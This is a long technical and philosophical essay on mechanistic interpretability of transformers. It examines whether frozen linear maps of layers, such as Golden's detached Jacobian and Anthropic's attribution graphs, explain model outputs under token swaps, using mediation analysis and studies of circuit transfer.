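Golden does apply old matrices to new prompts in one experiment, though for a different purpose. Steering means changing a model's internal vectors while it runs in order to push its text towards a topic. Golden computed the detached Jacobian of a middle layer for the phrase "The Golden Gate", which the model continues with "Bridge". Golden then applied it to the embeddings of an unrelated prompt and mixed the result with the layer's normal output:

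$$f_L(x) = \lambda\, f_L(x_{\text{new}}) + (1-\lambda)\, J_L^+(x_{\text{steer}})\, x_{\text{new}}$$

Here $f_L(x_{\text{new}})$ is the normal output of layer $L$ for the new prompt, $J_L^+(x_{\text{steer}})$ contains the matrices from the steering phrase, and $\lambda$ sets the proportions of the mixture. The remaining layers then process the mixture as usual.

Golden calls these pilot results and gives one example for each of three models. Qwen 3 8B continued "Here is a painting of the" with "Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco". Llama 3.1 8B, given a prompt about going to Arizona, wrote about the Grand Canyon but added a trail called the "Bright Golden Gate Bridge". Gemma 3 12B, given a prompt about New York, produced a Broadway show called "The Golden Gate Bridge Bridge". The main text gives no value for $\lambda$ and no comparison with other steering methods.

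Golden takes the success of steering as validation that the detached Jacobian "captures actual semantic representations". The examples do suggest that the matrices contain directions that later layers use as information about the bridge. They also show that changing the layer's output causes the text to change.

They do not show that the map makes correct predictions about new prompts, and the formula in fact implies the opposite. Suppose the matrices from "The Golden Gate" correctly predicted the layer's output for "Here is a painting of the". Then $J_L^+(x_{\text{steer}})\, x_{\text{new}}$ would equal $f_L(x_{\text{new}})$, and the mixture would be

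$$\lambda\, f_L(x_{\text{new}}) + (1-\lambda)\, f_L(x_{\text{new}}) = f_L(x_{\text{new}}).$$

If the old matrices gave the right output for the new prompt, the layer's output would stay the same for every value of $\lambda$, and there would be no steering. The method works because they give the wrong output, and the error points towards the bridge.

A much simpler map might steer the models equally well. The rank-one matrix that turns the embeddings of "The Golden Gate" into the layer's output turns any other input into a multiple of that output. Using it would amount to adding a scaled copy of that output, which is close to ordinary steering with a vector. If the rank-one matrix steered the three models equally well, the experiment would not be evidence for anything specific to the detached Jacobian.

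### Measured errors and a missing test

The closest published test of frozen maps is *RelP*, by Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025). They wanted a low-compute way to predict the effects of activation patching, the technique used in the experiment on the capitals of France and Germany. Their prompts were sentences such as "After Ann and Ben went to the shop, Ann gave a book to", which a good model should complete with "Ben". For each of 100 prompts, they made a second version with the two names swapped. They patched components from the second version into the first and measured how much the model's preference between the names changed.

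They then compared two predictions of these effects. Both multiply the change in a component's output by a coefficient. One takes the coefficient from the ordinary gradient. The other, RelP, freezes the normalisation denominators and activation gates, and splits products evenly in models with gated feed-forward networks. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual effects for four of the eight models, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship.

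| Model | Residual stream: gradient | Residual stream: RelP | Feed-forward: gradient | Feed-forward: RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.753 | 0.968 | 0.195 | 0.992 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.740 | 0.853 | 0.006 | 0.956 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.391 | 0.769 | 0.910 | 0.952 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.230 | 0.549 | 0.471 | 0.622 |

RelP did better than the gradient in 23 of the 24 comparisons across all eight models. The exception was the attention output in GPT-2 small, where the gradient did slightly better. Partly freezing the coefficients therefore gave better predictions for these larger changes than the ordinary gradient, which is accurate for very small ones. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues give normalisation as one reason that gradients predict poorly on the residual stream.

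This is the best evidence that freezing can help answer what-if questions, but it does not transfer directly to Golden's map. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did not freeze the attention weights, and they changed components inside the model instead of tokens. Correlation also ignores the size of the effects, so it would still be 1 if every prediction were half the true effect.

Results on other tasks are less encouraging. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared RelP with a method based on integrated gradients. Across six tasks and five models, the two methods' scores for the same example had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. Both are meant to approximate the effects of patching, so the weak agreement suggests that at least one often misranks components, though the comparison does not show which.

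No published study appears to have measured the error of Golden's own map after a token swap. The test would be simple:

1. Compute the detached Jacobian for a prompt, such as the one about the bridge out of Marin.
2. Replace one token and use the old matrices to predict the new output, $\hat{y}$.
3. Run the model on the changed prompt to get the true output, $y'$.
4. Divide the error by the size of the true change:

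$$E = \frac{\lVert \hat{y} - y' \rVert}{\lVert y' - y^* \rVert}$$

$E$ is 0 for a perfect prediction and 1 for a prediction of no change. In the earlier examples, moving the Swish unit's input from 1 to 2 gives an $E$ of 0.29, and the swap in the attention head gives 1.8, which is worse than predicting no change. The analyst should also record whether the map predicts the right next word. Once the matrices are available, each further swap requires only one multiplication and one run of the model, so testing thousands would be practical.

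The test should include the tangent line and the rank-one map for comparison. If the detached Jacobian did no better than the rank-one map, the information it takes from the network would not help it predict the effects of swaps. The test should also compare different kinds of swap, such as "bridge" for "tunnel" and "bridge" for "lemon". A low error for words with similar meanings would mean that the map meets a version of the neighbourhood requirement that defines closeness as similarity of meaning. If the error were near or above 1 even for those words, the fixed map would reproduce the model's answer without explaining how that answer depends on the words of the prompt.

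## What the map predicts when attention and gates are held fixed

Golden's map exactly predicts the network's output after any change to the embeddings, however large, provided the frozen factors (the attention weights, gates and normalisation denominators) are held fixed. To hold them fixed, an analyst runs the model on a prompt $x^*$ and stores each factor, then changes the embeddings and runs the real network again with every factor forced to its stored value.

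### Running the network with stored factors

Once the factors are constants, every remaining operation is a multiplication by a fixed matrix or an addition, so the network computes $J^+(x^*)\,x$ for every $x$. After the token swap in the previous section, the attention head output 7, while the map predicted 5.2. With its weights held at 0.8 and 0.2, the head outputs 5.2. Likewise, a Swish unit whose sigmoid is held at 0.7311 outputs 1.462 at an input of 2, as the map predicts.

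The experiment is practical because researchers routinely overwrite values inside a running network. It also fits Woodward's account, which allows a second intervention to hold one variable fixed while the first changes another. Under these two interventions, the generalisation "output = fixed matrix times input" holds for every change to the embeddings, so it meets the neighbourhood requirement however large the neighbourhood.

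Algebra guarantees this success, even for a transformer with random weights. But unlike reconstruction, the experiment distinguishes the detached Jacobian from the rank-one map. For the attention head, the rank-one map has coefficients of 0.24 and 0.48, which reproduce the original output of 6. When the first value falls to 4 and the attention weights stay the same, the rank-one map predicts 5.76, but the correct output is 5.2.

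The choice of what to freeze determines which experiment the map describes. For the product $y = x_1 x_2$ at (2, 3), the rules $3x_1$ and $2x_2$ can both be right, because each describes a different experiment in which the other factor is held fixed. The even split, $1.5x_1 + x_2$, is harder to interpret this way, because one would have to write the product as two halves and hold a different factor fixed in each.

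### Two routes from the input to the output

The input affects the output by two routes:

$$
\begin{aligned}
&\text{embeddings } x \;\longrightarrow\; \text{content carried} \;\longrightarrow\; \text{output } y\\
&\text{embeddings } x \;\longrightarrow\; \text{factors } r \;\longrightarrow\; \text{output } y
\end{aligned}
$$

A word affects the output in two ways. It supplies content that attention heads and feed-forward networks pass along, and it helps set the attention weights, gates and normalization denominators, which determine where content goes and how strongly. These settings together are the routing, $r$. If $A(r)$ denotes the matrices that a given routing produces, the output for input $x$ is $A(r)\,x$. Golden's map is $A(r^*)$, where $r^*$ is the routing for the original prompt. Because the map holds the routing fixed, it describes only the first effect.

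In a deep network, the two routes interact at every layer, because the content a head carries in one layer helps set the attention weights in the next. Holding all the factors fixed blocks the second route in every layer.

Statisticians and epidemiologists call the study of such cases mediation analysis. Suppose exercise makes people lose weight by burning energy but also makes them eat more. Eating is then a mediator, a variable through which exercise has part of its effect. The direct effect of exercise is the weight people would lose if they exercised but ate as much as before. According to *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019), Pearl formally defined such effects, building on work by the epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland.

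Pearl's controlled direct effect compares two values of the cause while the mediator stays at a value that the researcher chooses. The natural direct effect holds the mediator at the value it would have had without the change. In a network, where $x'$ is the new input, the natural direct effect is

$$A(r^*)\,x' - A(r^*)\,x^* = J^+(x^*)\,(x' - x^*),$$

which is the change that Golden's map predicts. It is also a controlled direct effect, with the factors set to $r^*$.

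The natural indirect effect does the reverse: it keeps the cause as it was and gives the mediator the value it would have had after the change. To measure it in a network, the analyst runs the new prompt, stores its factors, and forces them on the original prompt. For the attention head, the four possible runs are:

| Run | First value | Weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old token, old weights | 5 | 0.8, 0.2 | 6 |
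| New token, old weights | 4 | 0.8, 0.2 | 5.2 |
| Old token, new weights | 5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 7.5 |
| New token, new weights | 4 | 0.5, 0.5 | 7 |

The direct effect is −0.8, the indirect effect is +1.5 and the total effect is +1. The first two add up to 0.7, not 1, because the routes interact. The lower value matters less when its weight is also lower, so the direct effect would be −0.5 if measured at the new weights. *Longitudinal Mediation Analysis Using Natural Effect Models* (2019) makes the same point about statistical models, where an interaction can make the direct effect depend on the level of the mediator.

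*Fair Inference On Outcomes* (2017) defines the indirect effect slightly differently, as the change from 5.2 to 7, so that the direct and indirect effects add up to the total. Under this definition, the map's error after a token swap is exactly the indirect effect, and the error measure $E$ from the previous section is the size of that effect relative to the total effect. For the head, $E$ is 1.8 divided by 1, or 1.8.

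Natural effects are hard to measure in medicine. *Defining and estimating causal direct and indirect effects* (2015) explains that they require "cross-worlds" quantities, such as a treated patient's outcome with the mediator at its untreated value. Nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. These quantities are easy to measure in a neural network because an analyst can run the same network as often as necessary.

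*Semiparametric theory for causal mediation analysis* (2012) reports Pearl's view that controlled effects are more relevant to policy, while natural effects are more useful for understanding the mechanism by which a cause operates. This view can support a defender of Golden's map, which supplies the natural direct effect. But mediation analysts use that effect together with the natural indirect effect, which the map does not supply.

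### Anthropic's local replacement model

The best-known explanations of language models that use frozen factors come from Anthropic. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build what they call a local replacement model, which describes one prompt at a time in terms of learned features. A feature is a unit in a second network, and many features respond to something recognisable, such as the word "digital". The construction has four steps:

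1. Train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the outputs of the model's feed-forward networks. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the imitated outputs at that layer and all later ones. The training rewards solutions in which few features are active at a time.
2. Put the features in place of the feed-forward networks.
3. Run the original model on the prompt, then freeze the attention weights and normalisation denominators at the values they took.
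4. Add error terms, which are constants equal to the difference between each feed-forward network's actual output and the features' imitation of it.

The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. After the second step alone, the replacement predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. With the frozen factors and error terms, it matches the original's activations and outputs exactly on the chosen prompt.

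The one remaining nonlinearity is that a feature outputs zero until its input passes a threshold. While the same features stay on, everything else is linear, so a feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier features, token embeddings and error terms. Ameisen and colleagues draw these contributions as arrows in an attribution graph. They calculate each one by differentiating while holding the attention weights, denominators and feed-forward outputs constant, much as Golden does.

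Anthropic's local replacement model holds less fixed than Golden's map. Golden freezes the gates in the feed-forward networks, so nothing in the map can switch on or off. In the replacement model, a change to the input can push a feature over its threshold and alter what happens in later layers. It can therefore predict the effects of some hypothetical changes that a single matrix cannot, provided that its features respond as the original feed-forward networks do.

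The exact match is no evidence that the features reflect the network's computation, because the error terms would produce it with any features. Suppose one entry of a feed-forward network's output is 10. Good features might produce 9, leaving an error term of 1. Features unrelated to the computation might produce −3, leaving an error term of 13. Both versions give 10 on this prompt, but the error terms stay the same when the input changes, so the second version would probably predict the new output very badly.

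Ameisen and colleagues warn that the local replacement model can match every output of the original and still work differently. They use the term mechanistic faithfulness for how similarly the two models respond to perturbations. One possible failure involves the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which the model completes with "Denmark". Transcoders trained separately for each layer show a long chain of features for Copenhagen, each activating the next. The cross-layer version collapses this chain into features in the first layer. The resulting graph is easier to read, but it omits the chain even if the original model uses one.

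### How well the replacement responds to changes

In one test of mechanistic faithfulness, Ameisen and colleagues switched off the features one at a time in the graphs for 20 prompts and recorded the effects on later features. They compared these effects with the influence that each graph assigned to the feature. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly, was 0.72.

In a second test, Ameisen and colleagues perturbed the original model and the local replacement model in the same way. They compared the resulting changes by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes have the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. One layer later, the similarity was about 0.8 and the normalised squared error was about 0.4. The discrepancies grew over further layers, and the replacement model matched the sizes of the changes less accurately than their directions. They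 suspect that the frozen normalisation is partly responsible. In the original model, normalisation divides a larger vector by a larger number, which limits how far the perturbation can grow.

These results support the graphs as rough guides to which features matter, but not as precise accounts of how a change spreads through many layers. Because Ameisen and colleagues froze attention in the original model during the tests, even a perfect score would have shown only that the replacement predicted correctly how the original model behaves with its attention held fixed. They acknowledge that freezing attention also leaves the direct link between two features "nearly forced to be confirmed", so the informative part of a test is whether effects then spread as predicted, from one feature to a second and on to a third.

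### What frozen attention leaves out

Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the words "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". The attribution graph has three main paths, starting at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each leads through features for producing that word's first letter to features for producing "DAG". When the researchers suppressed one word's features, the features for its initial weakened, as the graph predicted.

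"National" has almost no influence in the attribution graph. Ameisen and colleagues think this is because the word mainly affects where the model attends. That would make sense, since the prompt already contains the N and the model has to continue from the next word. If they are right, the graph correctly shows that "National" contributes little content, but an analyst would be wrong to infer that the word was irrelevant to the answer. The graph cannot show whether they are right, because "National" would have the same near-zero influence if it affected neither content nor attention.

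In other cases the graph leaves out most of the explanation because it doesn't show why the model attended to a particular word. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph traces the answer to the earlier word "Sally", but doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt". When the model picks option B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended, the graph shows that it attended to option B but not how it identified the correct answer. Ameisen and colleagues write that in many cases this limitation makes their graphs "essentially useless".

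Golden's map has the same limitation. It would give the word "Sally" a matrix that carries information about the name to the end of the prompt. The attention weights in that matrix would depend on the first "Aunt", but the map would include them only as fixed numbers and wouldn't show what they depended on.

### Tracing the attention scores

A follow-up from the same company, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, makes part of the second route explicit. Before the softmax, a head computes a score for each pair of positions by comparing the vector at the attending position (the query side) with the vector at the position it might attend to (the key side). If each vector is approximately a sum of features, the score splits into a sum over pairs:

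$$\text{score} = q^\top W_{QK}\, k \approx \sum_{i,j} q_i^\top W_{QK}\, k_j,$$

where $q_i$ and $k_j$ are the feature components on the two sides and $W_{QK}$ is a fixed matrix. The full version also includes terms for biases and for whatever the features fail to capture.

For the Aunt Sally prompt, the important heads appeared to attend to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles in particular. The researchers weakened the "name of an aunt or uncle" features on the first "Sally", but only where the chosen heads compute their attention scores. The model stopped answering "Sally" and gave generic names for an aunt. This directly tests the second route, because the intervention changed where the heads attended without changing the content at "Sally".

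Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of the model's heads to get this result, but on fewer than half as many when they froze the attention of all the other heads. They suggest that when one head stops attending to a word, a head in a later layer compensates by starting to attend to it. A map with frozen attention cannot show this compensation, so it may overstate the effect of removing one head's contribution.

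The routing can also distinguish between two answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. One set of heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits and another when it does not, and in both cases the heads carry information from "banana" to the features behind the answer. Strengthening a "red" feature and weakening a "yellow" one on the query side of these heads was enough to change the model's answer from "Yes" to "No".

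The method explains attention scores but not attention weights, which depend on the scores of all the positions. Suppose that a head gives two positions weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Raising the second position's score by 1.39 would make the weights equal, but raising both scores by 1.39 would leave the weights unchanged. Explaining a high weight may therefore require explaining why other positions received low scores. Kamath and colleagues used a different kind of feature to keep track of the heads, but with these features the links that pass through the feed-forward networks are no longer linear. They warn that these links may hold only for the specific prompt.

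### Tests that let attention respond

Explanations that hold attention fixed may still help predict what happens when attention can change. This is likely if the direct effect is usually large compared with the indirect one. Two methods provide some evidence for this.

*DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) divides every vector in the model into parts, such as one for each token in the prompt, and passes them through the network with the attention weights and the activations of the feed-forward units held fixed. At every layer the parts add up exactly to the original vector, so the score of the predicted word can be split among the tokens. For "The capital of France is", "capital" accounts for 8.94 of the score for "Paris", and "France" for 5.06.

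To test the shares, Hong and colleagues removed the highest-scoring tokens from a prompt and ran the whole model on what was left, without holding attention fixed. On several Llama 2 and Qwen 2 models, removing the tokens that scored highest under DePass generally changed the probability of the correct answer more than removing those that scored highest under methods based on gradients or attention weights. DePass had no clear advantage in the opposite test, which kept only the highest-scoring tokens.

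Exactness also does not determine how each feed-forward unit's activation is divided among the tokens, because any shares that add up to one preserve the total. Hong and colleagues compared three rules for dividing it on Llama 2 7B. When they removed the top 10% of tokens, the probability of the correct answer changed by an average of 80.8% with a softmax rule, 64.8% with a second rule and 59.4% with a third. They adopted the softmax rule because it did best, but acknowledged its "heuristic origin". Intervening on the free network helped them choose between decompositions that were all exact.

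Although DePass freezes activations, its shares are not direct effects in Pearl's sense. If someone changed a token while holding a feed-forward unit's activation fixed, the unit's output would not change, so the direct effect through that unit would be zero. DePass still gives the token a share of the output. Golden's map avoids this problem by holding only the gate fixed and letting the other factor vary.

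*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) makes a more direct comparison in image generation. It builds local replacement models for FLUX.1 [schnell], a transformer that turns text into images by removing noise in several steps. Its attribution graphs freeze attention and normalisation, as Anthropic's do. It then removes features one at a time from the original model, allowing its attention to change.

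They did this for 86 graphs, comparing the predicted and actual effects of 30 influential features in each graph on one another. The average Spearman correlation was 0.68 for graphs of image features and 0.55 for graphs of text features, and individual graphs ranged from 0.32 to 0.90. Two other image generators averaged 0.62 and 0.58. The 0.68 average is close to Anthropic's 0.72, although the tests were not identical, so letting attention respond does not seem to ruin the predicted ranking.

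The comparison used absolute values and ranks, so a graph could score well while getting the direction or size of the effects wrong. The 86 graphs also came from case studies that Mazur and colleagues had already chosen to investigate. Finally, removing one feature at one position is a small change, whereas replacing a word in a prompt alters many features at once and may shift attention much more. We therefore cannot infer from these results how accurate Golden's map would be after a token swap.

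### Whether the question has shrunk

The map is exact when attention and gates are held fixed. A critic can still object that it explains the model's output only for a given routing, and that the routing may be what most needs explaining.

A defender of the map can reply that explanations always hold something fixed. A driver can use Haavelmo's pedal formula to explain a car's speed without explaining why the road is flat. Similarly, we can use Galileo's law to explain how long a stone takes to fall without explaining why the Earth has its mass. If these count as explanations, it seems unfair to reject the map because it holds the attention weights fixed.

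The map can get the direction of a change wrong because it holds the attention weights fixed. It predicts that the attention head's output will fall by 0.8, but the same token also changes the weights, and the output rises by 1. A formula for a car's speed on a flat road would fail in the same way if pressing the pedal also tilted the road. If pressing it one centimetre further added 10 kilometres per hour but created a slope that took away 15, the car would slow down, although the formula would still be correct for a road held level.

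The prompt, which the explanation cites as the cause, also sets the attention weights and gates, so they are not background conditions in the way that the Earth's mass is. Someone who asks what Llama would have said about a bridge out of Brooklyn is asking about a model whose attention weights and gates can change when the prompt contains "Brooklyn". An answer that keeps the weights and gates from the Marin prompt may be true of the artificial experiment but false of the model they asked about.

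The defender still has a good point, because Woodward counts direct causes as causes. When attention and gates are held fixed, the map correctly describes how the output depends on the content of each token. This is an explanation of a narrower fact, and it misleads only when presented as an account of everything the prompt does.

How much the map leaves out depends on the prompt. If replacing "Marin" with "Brooklyn" barely changes the attention weights and gates, the direct effect will be close to the total effect and the map will answer the original question well. For "Aunt Sally", the important step is finding the right word to attend to, and the map will leave that step out. An analyst can find out which case applies by repeating the four runs used for the attention head on the whole model. Letting the attention weights change while holding the gates and denominators fixed would then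 show how much of the indirect effect depends on attention. To explain that part, the analyst would have to treat the attention weights as variables, as Kamath and colleagues begin to do. Hitchcock and Woodward would count this as a gain in depth.

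## How far across inputs an explanation must hold

A fixed linear map may fail if even one word of the prompt changes. How much that matters depends on whether working on other prompts makes an explanation deeper or only more widely applicable.

### A new prompt as a new state or a new system

A generalisation can hold for other possible states of the system being explained. It can also hold for other systems, a property that Hitchcock and Woodward call scope. They argue that only generality over states of the same system makes an explanation deeper. They imagine one neural circuit that occurs in animals as different as snails and humans, and another that occurs in a single species of snail. The rules for the widespread circuit have greater scope, but the two sets of rules explain equally deeply if they hold under exactly the same changes to the neurons.

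It is also easy to widen an explanation's scope artificially. Someone could join Galileo's law of falling bodies to the Boyle–Charles law of gases and call the result one law. It would cover more systems than Galileo's law, but the half about gases would not help explain why a stone took three seconds to fall. Golden's result that an exact map exists at every prompt is general in this sense. It covers every prompt and every model of a suitable design, but it does not show how any output would change.

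Whether a map's failure on new prompts counts against it depends on what we take the system to be. If the system is the model with its weights fixed, a prompt puts the model into a state. Replacing "Marin" with "Brooklyn" is then like dropping the same stone from another height, and a map that fails after the replacement has a very narrow range of invariance. If the system is instead the computation on one prompt, with its own attention weights and gates, the Brooklyn prompt starts a different computation, which the Marin map does not have to cover. Golden's phrase "many equivalent linear systems" suggests this second reading.

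The variables in the explanation are a reason to treat the model alone as the system. Golden's map computes the output from the embeddings, and a new prompt of the same length gives those embeddings new values. For the prompt to help define the system, the explanation would have to cite other causes, such as the activity of certain attention heads. Explanations in terms of circuits often do this. The prompt is then a background condition, and the researcher has to find out for which prompts the explanation holds.

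Even on the other reading, generality over prompts can add depth. A rule that showed how the matrices depend on the prompt would improve on a separate map for each prompt, just as Newton's laws improve on separate formulas for falling objects on Earth and Mars. The two kinds of generality are not always easy to tell apart, and *Plumbing metaphysical explanatory depth*, which extends the interventionist account beyond causes, treats distinguishing them as a separate methodological issue.

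### Breadth and guidance

Philosophers call a generalisation stable if it holds under many background conditions. Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (2018) argue in *Stability, Breadth and Guidance* that this term covers two different virtues.

A generalisation is broad if it holds in a wide range of circumstances. Suppose a gene makes people take risks. "The gene causes bungee-jumping" holds only for carriers who can afford a jump and live near a place that offers one. "The gene causes risk-taking" holds for them and many other carriers, so it is broader.

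A generalisation has guidance if it specifies the circumstances in which it holds. High cholesterol causes heart disease only if it is low-density cholesterol. "High cholesterol causes heart disease" and "high low-density cholesterol causes heart disease" therefore hold for the same patients, but a doctor can identify those patients only from the second statement.

The two virtues can conflict. Suppose a treatment usually cures patients with variant A of a gene. It also cures some patients with variant B but makes others worse, and nobody can predict which. "The treatment causes recovery" covers more of the recoveries than "Among patients with variant A, the treatment causes recovery", but the narrower claim is safer to act on.

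According to Blanchard and colleagues, Hitchcock and Woodward's account of depth accommodates guidance but not breadth, because making a background condition explicit adds depth on that account. But guidance and depth differ somewhat. Blanchard and colleagues count "in circumstances B, the gene causes bungee-jumping" as an improvement in guidance. For Hitchcock and Woodward, naming a condition adds depth only if the generalisation also specifies what would happen if the condition changed.

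Suppose we label a linear map with its prompt: "On the prompt 'The bridge out of Marin is the', the output equals these matrices times the embeddings." This statement is true and clear about where it applies. But it has almost no breadth, and the only guidance it gives is one prompt on which the map is safe to use. We can't tell from it whether the matrices would be nearly the same for "The road out of Marin is the", because it doesn't identify which features of the prompt they depend on.

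Knowing a mechanism can supply this kind of information. Blanchard and colleagues give the example of a synapse, where one neuron releases a chemical through a channel, and the chemical crosses a gap and binds to receptors on another. Someone who knows these steps can work out that the signal will fail if the channel malfunctions or a drug already occupies the receptors. Similarly, an analyst who knew what makes a head attend to "Marin" could work out when a map computed for that prompt will stop working.

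### A small neighbourhood of one prompt

The narrowest range worth testing is a small region around the embeddings of one prompt. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, developed a way to prove that an attention head behaves the same way throughout such a region. They calculate bounds on the head's attention that hold at every point in the region, rather than sampling points.

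Zhang and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 124 million parameters. Previous research had classified two heads in its first layer, 0.1 and 0.10, as duplicate-token heads, which attend from a repeated token to its earlier occurrence. Zhang and colleagues wrote 60 sentences in which a person's name appears twice. They tried to prove that the same token would receive the most attention even if every number in every embedding changed by up to a given radius.

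With a radius of 0.0005, the proof succeeded on all 60 sentences for head 0.10 but on only one for head 0.1. At 0.001, it still succeeded on 95% of the sentences for head 0.10 but on none for head 0.1. At 0.002, it failed for both heads. An analyst who relied only on the original sentences and the heads' shared label would have missed most of this difference.

Part of the gap was visible without any perturbation, since head 0.1 showed the expected attention on only 36 of the 60 sentences, while head 0.10 showed it on all 60. Where a proof is missing, the attention may still stay the same throughout the region, because the calculated bounds can be wider than the true range. The proofs do establish that head 0.10's choice of token is stable on these sentences.

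The regions are too small to contain any other sentence, so the proofs don't cover what happens when someone changes a word. Zhang and colleagues estimate that radii of 0.001 to 0.002 are 3–7% of the distance to the nearest token swap, and the radius of 0.0005 covers even less.

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues used regions that did contain other sentences. In BERT-tiny, a small model trained to judge whether a text is positive or negative, two heads passed every test within a radius of 0.002. They then replaced this region with one spanned by five paraphrases of a sentence. Across three sets of paraphrases, one head kept its most-attended token in 43–57% of cases and the other in 0–57%. Passing a test near one prompt was therefore a poor guide to stability across paraphrases.

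Stable attention does not by itself confirm an explanation. The proofs show that the most-attended token stays the same, but testing an explanation requires an intervention that it predicts will change the attention. If head 0.10 attends to the earlier copy of a name because it is a copy, then moving that copy should move the attention, and replacing it with another name should weaken or redirect the attention. A head that always attended to the third token would also be stable, but its attention would not follow the name.

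### Families of prompts

Similar real prompts may share an explanation. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) looked for families of prompts that do, by tracing a separate circuit for each prompt and comparing the circuits.

Their method traces why a head attends to a particular token. It divides the vectors that the head compares into signals, each the contribution of one earlier component along one direction. It then removes the most influential signals one at a time, recalculating the attention weight after each removal, until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed signals become links in the circuit. The method then repeats this for the attention heads that wrote those signals, working back towards the start of the model. Because it lets the attention weights change, the method can explain them, whereas Golden's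 map holds them fixed.

Each prompt required the model to choose between two names, as in the RelP experiment. The prompts used 15 wordings and two name orders, with the correct name either first or second in the opening pair. In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly into two clusters by name order. In Pythia 160M, a model of similar size, they formed a larger number of small clusters that followed the wording. The same task thus divides into different families in different models, so a researcher cannot identify the families from the task alone.

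Head 9.9 of GPT-2 small moves the correct name to the end of the sentence in both orders, but the signals it receives differ markedly between the two families. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and head 9.9 uses this mark to find the name. In "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", the answer is the first name, so the same mark would point to the wrong person. The head relies instead on more general cues about repeated or parallel structure.

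"Head 9.9 finds the second name in the pair" is therefore a reasonable explanation for one family of inputs and false for the other. Adding the order of the names as a condition would make it more useful. Specifying which signals the head receives for each order would explain more, because it would also let us predict the effect of reversing the names.

The descriptions of the signals are less well supported than the clusters. A language model wrote them, and a separate model call checked whether they fitted. In GPT-2 small, 63% of the signals were interpretable by a statistical test that compared each description with random text, but only 31% were in Gemma 2 2B. Franco and colleagues call the interpretations suggestive, not conclusive.

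How wide a family of inputs an explanation can cover also depends on how much detail it includes. Franco and colleagues gave the task to mGPT, a multilingual model, in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. The circuits clustered first by the order of the names and then by language. The four languages shared many heads and other components, but not all of the signals between them. An explanation that includes only the components could cover all four languages, while one that also includes the signals might cover only one. The differences between the circuits tracked how closely related the languages are, with a correlation of 0.88 on one measure, though four languages give only six pairs to compare.

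### Variants of a task

Most research on circuits makes a broader claim, namely that one circuit carries out a whole task. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this by finding a circuit on one version of a task and trying it on another. They measured success by faithfulness:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

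Here $m$ is how much more weight the model gives the correct answer than an alternative. $G$ is the full model. For $C$, only the circuit runs normally, and everything else takes its values from a prompt with a different answer. For $\varnothing$, every component takes its values from that prompt. A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model.

The experiment covered three models (GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B) and 32 versions of four tasks. The versions of a task differed in syntax, complexity or subject matter, but the task stayed the same. A circuit failed to transfer to another version if it did worse there than the circuit found on that version, by more than random variation would explain.

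| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two names | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Recalling what a box contains | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Both circuits transferred in fewer than a third of the 136 pairs, but 101 of those pairs come from the box task, so the totals mostly reflect one kind of problem. In this task, the prompt lists which object is in which box and then asks about one of them. A circuit that Rai and colleagues found in Qwen for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. On repeated sequences, both circuits transferred in every pair.

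A circuit can also be faithful on a wide range of prompts without describing one mechanism. Rai and colleagues extracted a single circuit from Llama using an equal mix of addition problems and the box task. It scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes, at least as well as the circuits found on each task alone. Those separate circuits failed almost completely on each other's task, with scores of −0.17 and 0.12. Only 28% of the connections in the mixed circuit appeared in both separate circuits, and almost all the rest appeared in one of them. Like joining Galileo's law to the law of gases, combining the tasks increases the scope, but each part still explains only its own cases.

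Circuits found on different inputs can have different connections and still use the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports such a case in a copying task, where the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again and should continue with D. The task stayed the same, but four conditions drew tokens from different frequency bands, ranging from rare to common in the training data. A fifth condition mixed tokens according to their natural frequency. The researchers extracted three circuits per condition in each of five Pythia models, for a total of 75.

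The circuits for different token-frequency bands had different connections, and the circuits for rare tokens were systematically larger. But connections found on one band generally worked on the others too. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal states between bands gave no sign that the model processed the bands differently. Repeated extractions on the same band also produced different circuits that did the same job. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this mismatch between structure and function phantom specialisation.

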